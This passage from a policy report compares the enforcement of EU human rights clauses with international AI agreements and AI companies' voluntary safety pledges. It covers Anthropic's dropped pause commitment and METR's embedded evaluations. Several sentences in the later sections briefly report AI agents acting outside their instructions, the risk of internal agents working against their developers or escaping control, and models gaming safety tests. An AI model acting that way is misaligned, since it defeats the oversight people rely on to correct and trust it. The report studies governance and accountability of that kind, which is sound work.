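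Whether Côte d'Ivoire counts as a success depends on the standard used. Portela counts it as one because aid resumed. Dipama and Parlar Dal looked at the effect on democracy in Côte d'Ivoire, Niger and Zimbabwe, and found a modest effect in most cases. They also quote an earlier study by Selma Roth, which concluded that consultations and measures seemed to have had no effect in Côte d'Ivoire or Zimbabwe.

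### Evidence from other treaties

Values clauses attach human rights promises to trade agreements, and the two kinds of treaty have very different records. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed research on treaties of all kinds. According to Hoffman's account of the ten-year project, published by Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They combined the results of the 82 better studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

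One likely reason is that a broken trade promise hurts companies in the other country, which then press their government to respond. When a government tortures its citizens, few people abroad lose money. A values clause is meant to give human rights promises the same incentives as trade promises, but this works only if governments are willing to put trade at risk over human rights.

Hoffman's team also found that, of the design features negotiators could change, only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make human rights and environmental treaties more effective. This supports Hafner-Burton's view that governments respond to material penalties. But the team found that successful treaties worked mainly through social pressure and shared norms, which are closer to the persuasion she doubts.

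### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | States with and without hard standards, 1972–2002 | About six points more likely to improve, for a state at level 4 | States that joined may have differed from the start |
| Spilker and Böhmelt | Similar country-years with and without hard standards, 1977–2009 | No detectable effect | Imprecise estimates |
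| Donno and Neureiter | Developing countries' relations with the EU | Better rights only where dependence on EU aid was higher | Dependence may also make enforcement more likely |
| Jung | Countries before and after EU agreements, 1991–2019 | A small gain in some countries, none from stricter clauses | The gain barely passes a lenient test |
| Portela | Seven suspensions of EU aid | Five ended with aid restored | The EU judged its own success |
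| Crawford, in Crawford and Kacarska | 29 countries that lost aid in the 1990s | Mostly no contribution to democratic reform | Most of the sanctions were weak |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Most statistical studies measure torture, killings and political imprisonment, whereas the EU has mostly used its clause after coups and flawed elections. If the clause helped to restore elections but left the police as brutal as before, Portela would record a success and Spilker and Böhmelt would find almost no effect, and both results could be right.

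Hafner-Burton, Spilker and Böhmelt, and Jung also compare countries that have clauses or agreements with countries that do not, while Portela and Crawford study penalties. Most countries with a clause have never faced a penalty, so a study of all of them will find little effect unless the clause deters abuses even where no penalty is imposed. A study of penalties leaves out governments that gave in before they were penalised and those that the EU never challenged.

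Donno and Neureiter's finding is probably the most useful for judging a particular case, because it helps explain the others. If clauses work only in countries that depend on EU aid, the average effect across all countries will be small, and the heavily dependent countries Portela studied will look like successes. But aid dependence is little help in predicting what would happen if the EU suspended tariff cuts under a negotiated agreement. The EU has never used the clause to do this, so no study can measure the effect.

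### Dialogue and conditions before signature

Some diplomats and researchers argue that talking with a government, or making it meet conditions before signing an agreement, achieves more than imposing sanctions, which can drive a partner away. In *The EU's Conditionality Policy*, Zwagemakers notes that developing countries often see human rights clauses as an offence to their sovereignty and sometimes turn to less demanding trading partners.

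Timing matters because the EU can withhold an agreement's benefits before signing simply by doing nothing. Concluding an association agreement requires every member state's consent, so one determined government can insist on reforms first. After signing, the benefits continue unless the EU acts to suspend them, and a blocking minority in the Council is enough to prevent a suspension of trade benefits, as the dispute over Israel shows.

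Slovakia is the best example of conditions that worked before the benefits were granted. In the 1990s the European Commission advised against opening membership talks, citing the treatment of the opposition and of the Hungarian and Roma minorities. By 1999 it had concluded that Slovakia met the political conditions. But Slovak voters had replaced their government in 1998, and EU membership is worth far more than an ordinary trade agreement. Hafner-Burton includes the case but says membership talks show this kind of influence at its best.

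For ordinary agreements, the evidence is thin. Jung examined whether countries carried out fewer executions while negotiating with the EU, which campaigns against the death penalty, and concluded that the prospect of an agreement had a moderating influence. The results give little support for that conclusion, because the estimated drop in executions during negotiations was not statistically significant in any version of the analysis. Negotiations also appeared to weaken the link between repressive trading partners and executions, but this effect lost significance once Jung controlled for other differences between countries.

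Dipama and Parlar Dal report that researchers generally consider conditions within an existing agreement more effective than conditions set beforehand. A donor that specifies everything in advance has less room to react to later events, and it may have no legal instrument to back its demands. A government can also make reforms to get an agreement and reverse them once it has the benefits.

The case for dialogue is stronger when dialogue means formal consultations. Portela credits the intensive exchanges under Cotonou for many of the good outcomes and notes that earlier suspensions without such exchanges had failed, as in Nigeria and Sudan in the 1990s. Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania made enough progress during consultations that the EU never suspended their aid.

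But those governments wanted a transition anyway, and they were negotiating with a donor that could cut their funding. EU officials also told Portela that governments that cooperated during consultations were often much slower to carry out reforms afterwards. Consultations under Cotonou combined talks with threats, so they are not evidence that talks work better than threats. The EU's human rights dialogue with Vietnam, which the Commission preferred to suspension, is closer to a test of talks alone, and the complainant in the Ombudsman case saw no improvement from it.

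## Applying the same checks to international AI agreements

By December 2026, governments had produced one treaty on AI and human rights, a series of joint declarations on AI safety, and some understandings between the United States and China. None gives one government a way to penalise another for breaking its commitments. The treaty, which is the closest AI counterpart to a values clause, is not yet in force.

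### The Council of Europe convention: duties and exceptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

Unlike the early EU clauses, the convention imposes obligations. Most of its articles on duties begin with "Each Party shall" (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must adopt or maintain measures to keep the use of AI consistent with their human rights obligations. Other articles cover privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain to an authority in their own country. Governments must also assess whether to ban particular uses of AI.

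These duties mostly require governments to have measures in place, and each government chooses its own. Some duties are weaker still, since measures to protect democratic institutions only have to "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine those institutions, and governments must require testing before first use only "where appropriate". A government with a weak law could argue that it had complied, as South Korea successfully did over ratifying labour conventions.

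The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations so far. The EU and Norway will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them.

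The convention also has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, including an army's use of AI to select targets. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. The research exception covers much of the work that AI companies do on their most advanced models before release.

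Suppose Tavora has joined the convention, and its police use facial recognition to identify people at a peaceful protest. The police are a public authority, so the convention covers them. When Norway objects, Tavora replies that the cameras protect national security. Norway answers that security work must still respect human rights law, which protects peaceful assembly. No outside body has the power to decide who is right. If a shopping centre had run the same cameras for its own purposes, the answer would depend on Tavora's declaration about private companies, which Tavora could rewrite after the complaint arrived.

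### What can follow a breach

Each party must set up or name at least one independent body in its own country to oversee compliance, and must give that body adequate powers and resources. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, the party must also report its actions to the Conference of the Parties, where all the participating governments meet.

The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help with the "friendly settlement of disputes". The convention gives it no power to investigate and does not set its voting rules. The parties have a year after the convention enters into force to agree on rules of procedure by consensus. Two governments in a dispute must seek a solution through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", which could include arbitration only if both agreed.

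The AI convention has no equivalent of the non-execution clause. A government that wanted to retaliate would have to rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which generally requires all the other parties to a multilateral treaty to agree before they suspend it. Suspension would also be pointless, because it would only free the offender from its duties, whereas suspending an EU trade agreement takes away the offender's tariff cuts.

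The nearest thing to a sanction in the Council of Europe's AI convention is in Article 23. If the Council has expelled a state for seriously violating the Council's founding principles, the Conference of the Parties may restrict that state's participation in the Conference's work. Mercosur's suspension of Paraguay was a similar penalty.

The Council of Europe's own members face a stronger check under another treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, because individuals can take them to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police had apparently traced by facial recognition after he staged a solo protest on the Moscow metro. But the Council of Europe had expelled Russia the year before, and Russia no longer carries out the court's judgments, so the case in effect ended with that ruling.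 Signatories from outside the organisation, such as the United States and Japan, have never been subject to the court.

### Signatures without ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The others include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. China has not signed.

Only the EU has ratified the convention, completing the process on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As of late October, the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification.

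The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, and none of its member states has signed separately. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including three of the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Norway or the United Kingdom. If they did so before the end of 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The first national reports would be due by April 2029, more than four and a half years after the convention opened for signature.

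Until then, the signatories have only the general duty under treaty law not to defeat the convention's purpose. Entry into force would also change little for companies in the EU, because they are already subject to the AI Act, which the EU passed before it signed the convention. The act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. As with some of the EU's aid suspensions, these fines would exist without the treaty.

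### Summit declarations since Bletchley

Governments have mostly dealt with the risks of the most advanced AI, often called frontier AI, through non-binding declarations. The first came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and resolved to work together to understand the risks. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the summit that the risks "demand new solutions", as UNRIC's *Secretary-General* records.

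The Bletchley Declaration set no rule that a government could break. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closer to setting one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they stated an ambition to develop proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The governments that missed their target faced no consequences, and they had not broken a promise because they had described the target only as an ambition.

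On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a more specific text, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders want mandatory testing and independent evaluation before companies release their models. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

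Such an institution would provide a trigger and a fact-finder, which the existing AI agreements lack. But the leaders only called for these measures. Several of them head governments that could propose mandatory testing in their own parliaments, but the text does not commit them to do so. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls made at the UN that week but said the situation required "practical solutions".

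### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

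Counts of the declaration's signatories differ because it stayed open to new signatures. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, while Sakana AI, a Japanese company, no longer appeared.

The published texts also differ. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in four areas, including verification. The Canadian version omits verification. One missing word may not matter much, but a government that later resisted outside checks could quote whichever version suited it. The Council of Europe avoids this problem by keeping one official copy of its convention.

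The strength of the commitments varies with the verb. Companies "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control. The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, and so goes further than the convention. Companies will support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gave evaluators little access could cite both conditions.

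Promises about reporting incidents are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so a signatory that reported nothing would probably not be in breach.

Governments and companies also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", meaning standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on each country's law, and in a country with no such standards the promise requires nothing. The authority that judges compliance also answers to a government that has signed the declaration.

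A few of the promises are concrete enough to test. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for evaluation material. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Anyone could check in a year whether these exist, but the declaration sets no deadline, so a government that had done nothing could say it was still working on them.

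Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which did sign, are American companies, so the government with the most power over them has promised nothing under the declaration.

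### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, have dealt with each other separately. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

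This fails the first check, because without a text nobody can tell what either side promised. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer once approved the software that selects the targets. Each government could choose the reading that fits what its armed forces already do.

The incident channel may be more useful than the guardrails. It could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, and it requires neither to admit a breach. But sharing information is at most a form of consultation, the second of the six stages of enforcement.

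### The UN proposal

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

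Guterres told the Security Council the next day that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or close a reactor, but no international AI agreement gives anyone a similar power.

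The UN has two new bodies that could help prepare a framework. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, according to UN India. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The panel can supply evidence about risks, but its job is not to rule on whether a particular government has kept its commitments. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lets every country take part and first met in Geneva in July. GDN Online reported that its purpose was to discuss how to set rules, not to negotiate a treaty.

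Guterres cannot force governments to meet his deadline, and he will leave office before it arrives. He steps down at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments to meet it.

### The results of the checks

| Instrument | Obligation | Trigger for a response | Fact-finder | Decision rule | Penalty |
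|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, to adopt measures, once in force | None beyond a dispute between parties | National oversight bodies and governments' own reports | Consensus on rules of procedure; no voting rule yet for recommendations | None |
| Summit declarations from Bletchley onward | Political aims only | None | None | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None on the signatories | Proposed: capability thresholds | Proposed: an international institution | Not specified | None |
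| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political commitments, many of them qualified | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | None shared | None |
| US-China statements, autumn 2026 | No published text on guardrails or military use | None | None | Both governments would have to agree | None |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Proposed: independent oversight | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

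No government appears to have formally accused another of breaching any of these instruments. A complaint under the convention would be premature, and the declarations create no body to receive one. Critics who allege broken promises on AI safety have mostly accused companies, including over commitments those companies made at the Seoul summit.

The lack of complaints is not evidence that governments have complied, because a critic of the Bletchley Declaration has no treaty article to cite and can name no institution that should act on it. The complainant in the Ombudsman's Vietnam case lost, but could point to both.

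### The case for soft agreements

Defenders of soft agreements do not expect them to punish anyone, but argue that governments first need to agree on basics such as which risks matter and how to test for them. They also argue that states that would refuse a binding treaty may join a declaration, and that the rules can become stricter once those states have joined.

The EU's own human rights clause developed this way. The Lomé Convention took 11 years to go from mentioning human rights in its preamble to having a suspension procedure. A declaration can also help create the social pressure and shared norms that Hoffman's team credited for successful treaties.

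There are some signs of this in AI. After the early summits, governments built a network of institutes that test advanced models, and the signatories of the Paris Call want to use that network to make test results easier to compare. The preamble to the Council of Europe convention allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. The convention's loose rules on private companies may also have made it easier for the United States to sign on the first day.

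The evidence on reluctant states is less encouraging, because the declarations have not kept the two most important governments, the United States and China, in the process as the text became stricter. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to very little, but neither signed the Paris Call, which would have committed them to somewhat more. A change of president in Washington explains part of this, so it does not prove that firmer wording drives states away.

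The convention would also be difficult to strengthen. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any one of them could block an amendment that added penalties. Governments that wanted penalties could instead adopt a separate protocol, but it would bind only those that joined, and the states most likely to face penalties could stay out.

Lomé also became stricter in circumstances that AI agreements do not share. The ACP states disliked the new condition, but they wanted the Community's aid. Under the AI agreements, no government or institution gives the others a benefit that it could make conditional in the same way.

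## Applying the same checks to companies' voluntary safety pledges

AI companies have made more specific promises about safety than governments have, and critics have accused several companies of breaking them. Besides the Paris Call, companies have signed joint pledges at the White House and at the Seoul summit, and most leading developers have written their own safety frameworks. Unlike a trade agreement, a company's public promise often has no other party who can complain about a breach, so it can be unclear who is entitled to object.

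### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, sharing information about risks with governments and one another, and protecting the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

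The July commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a company's best model if it trailed the leaders'. The September version instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one. This covered more models but still left out any new model that was no more powerful than the company's existing best.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went further. Longterm Wiki counts 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 that would define the point at which a risk became intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model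 if it could not keep the risks below that point.

This obligation is clearer than those in most AI agreements between governments, and it has a trigger. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Cambodia would have had similar control over its tariff preferences if it had chosen which violations would lead to their withdrawal and then ruled on whether it had committed any.

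Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic's original policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

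The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

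### Scores for compliance

The 2025 study of the White House commitments scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024. It used a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and based the scores on public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 66%, but the average for all 16 companies was a little over half. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

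The rubric counts only what companies disclose, so a company that secures its weights very well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and one that exaggerates its security gets credit. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of conduct. They do show that most of the companies gave the public no way to tell whether they had kept their word on weight security.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers a wider range of safety practices and gives companies letter grades. The best overall grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+, received by Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades are less useful for deciding whether a company broke a particular promise, because they depend partly on the reviewers' judgement and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI.

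In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the frameworks scored low. The researchers accept that this may be natural in a young industry, but they also found commitments so vague that outsiders could not determine whether a company had kept them. Vague drafting also helps a government that wants to break a treaty, but the other side has to agree to the treaty's wording, whereas a company can write its framework without anyone else's agreement.

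In 2026 the newest assessments examined the risks of companies' models rather than their promises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents that the companies use internally might work against their developers' intentions. That risk matters more to the public than a missed deadline, but a company can have a dangerous model even if it keeps all its promises, or break a promise without endangering anybody.

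Even a well-informed outsider may struggle to judge whether a company has kept its pledge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about safety "that can be cleanly verified or falsified". No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may only have taught the model to do well on the tests. The panel in the South Korean labour case could compare a statute with established ILO principles, but evaluators of AI models have no equivalent standard.

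### Late reports and missed deadlines

One of the earliest disputes was over a pledge four major developers made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let government testers examine their models before release. Almost six months later, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

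Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined the model.

The two sides disagreed about when the duty to report began. Google treated the first version as an experiment, although the public could already use it. If a company can call a release experimental and publish its safety tests later, a promise to publish them on release has little force.

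xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit and promised to finish it within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that the deadline had passed. xAI published a final version in August. As with Korea's labour conventions, the company did what it had promised after others complained, but nobody can show that the complaint was the reason.

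In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and it extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

The three-day delay was trivial, and a longer interval may well produce better tests. But Anthropic itself discovered the breach, assessed its seriousness and then relaxed the rule. In May 2025, the same month it put its stricter security standard into effect, Anthropic also narrowed that standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

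### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the industry's best-known promise. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up, in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

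Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) says the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were low-risk. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

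Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but they mostly had not. It added that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels, citing a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive gave TIME a blunter reason, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

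Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. The clarification adds little because Anthropic already had that freedom, just as the EU's human rights clause with Canada adds little by mentioning termination of a trade agreement that either side could already leave.

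Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Anthropic's defence is that it always intended the policy to be a living document, explained the change publicly, and made it before reaching the higher levels. Judged by the policy's text, this defence is fairly strong. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were approaching the thresholds, so anyone who had relied on it lost it when it might have made a difference.

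A party to a treaty normally needs the other side's consent to change its obligations. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026 without needing any outsider's agreement.

The policy affected Anthropic's conduct while the earlier versions were in force. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet its own standard, and that it could do so at reasonable cost. It is harder to say whether the promise ever restrained Anthropic when restraint would have meant losing a lead over competitors.

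Companies sometimes slow down without having promised to. By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety, as Cotra notes. The European Community likewise cut aid to Uganda although no clause provided for it.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers say more than 1,000 people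 had signed by 24 November.

Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared and closed 17% higher, the Associated Press reported. The rise makes it hard to argue that breaking or abandoning a safety pledge had become expensive, although the statement may still have had some effect, since investors had many other reasons to buy the shares.

| Dispute | Who objected | Who decided whether it was a breach | Cost to the company |
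|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests, 2024 | Anthropic itself | Anthropic | None, and it gained a longer deadline |
| Google's late model card, 2025 | 60 British parliamentarians | Nobody with authority over the pledge | Criticism |
| xAI's late framework, 2025 | A watchdog group | Nobody with authority over the pledge | Criticism |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2026 | Outside researchers and over 1,000 signatories | Nobody with authority over the pledge | Criticism, but a rising share price on its first day of trading |

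The closest thing to a separate judge is inside Anthropic's own structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy. Both arrangements make it harder for managers to hide a breach, but Anthropic wrote the rules for them and can revise those rules too.

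### METR inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised this in September, after the incidents with AI agents increased demands for independent checks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the team has six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

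Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The first results came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

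METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

These numbers matter because one threshold in Anthropic's policy is AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, just short of a doubling, though METR's uncertainty extends well above and below that. The comparison is even less exact because the policy's example of normal progress was an earlier period, 2018 to 2024.

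In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of that threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR's assessment is about as close as any outsider has come to a finding under a company's own safety policy, but it falls well short of a finding of breach.

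Outside review can also lead to smaller corrections. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and expected the company to revise the public version in line with the changes described in METR's updated review. METR said it would publish a further review if the new text materially changed its opinion.

The main weakness of the November report is that readers cannot see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So when a report is about how a company builds its models, narrow categories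 of redaction can cover most of the evidence that matters.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

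Byrne's position is stronger, because lawmakers can receive a confidential copy without rivals getting anything. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. Either way, its voluntary promises give the committee no right to see the evidence.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two have similar daily access, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there and work for an authority that can penalise the bank. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and if it found a serious breach, its strongest response would be to publish what it could.

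### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate task:

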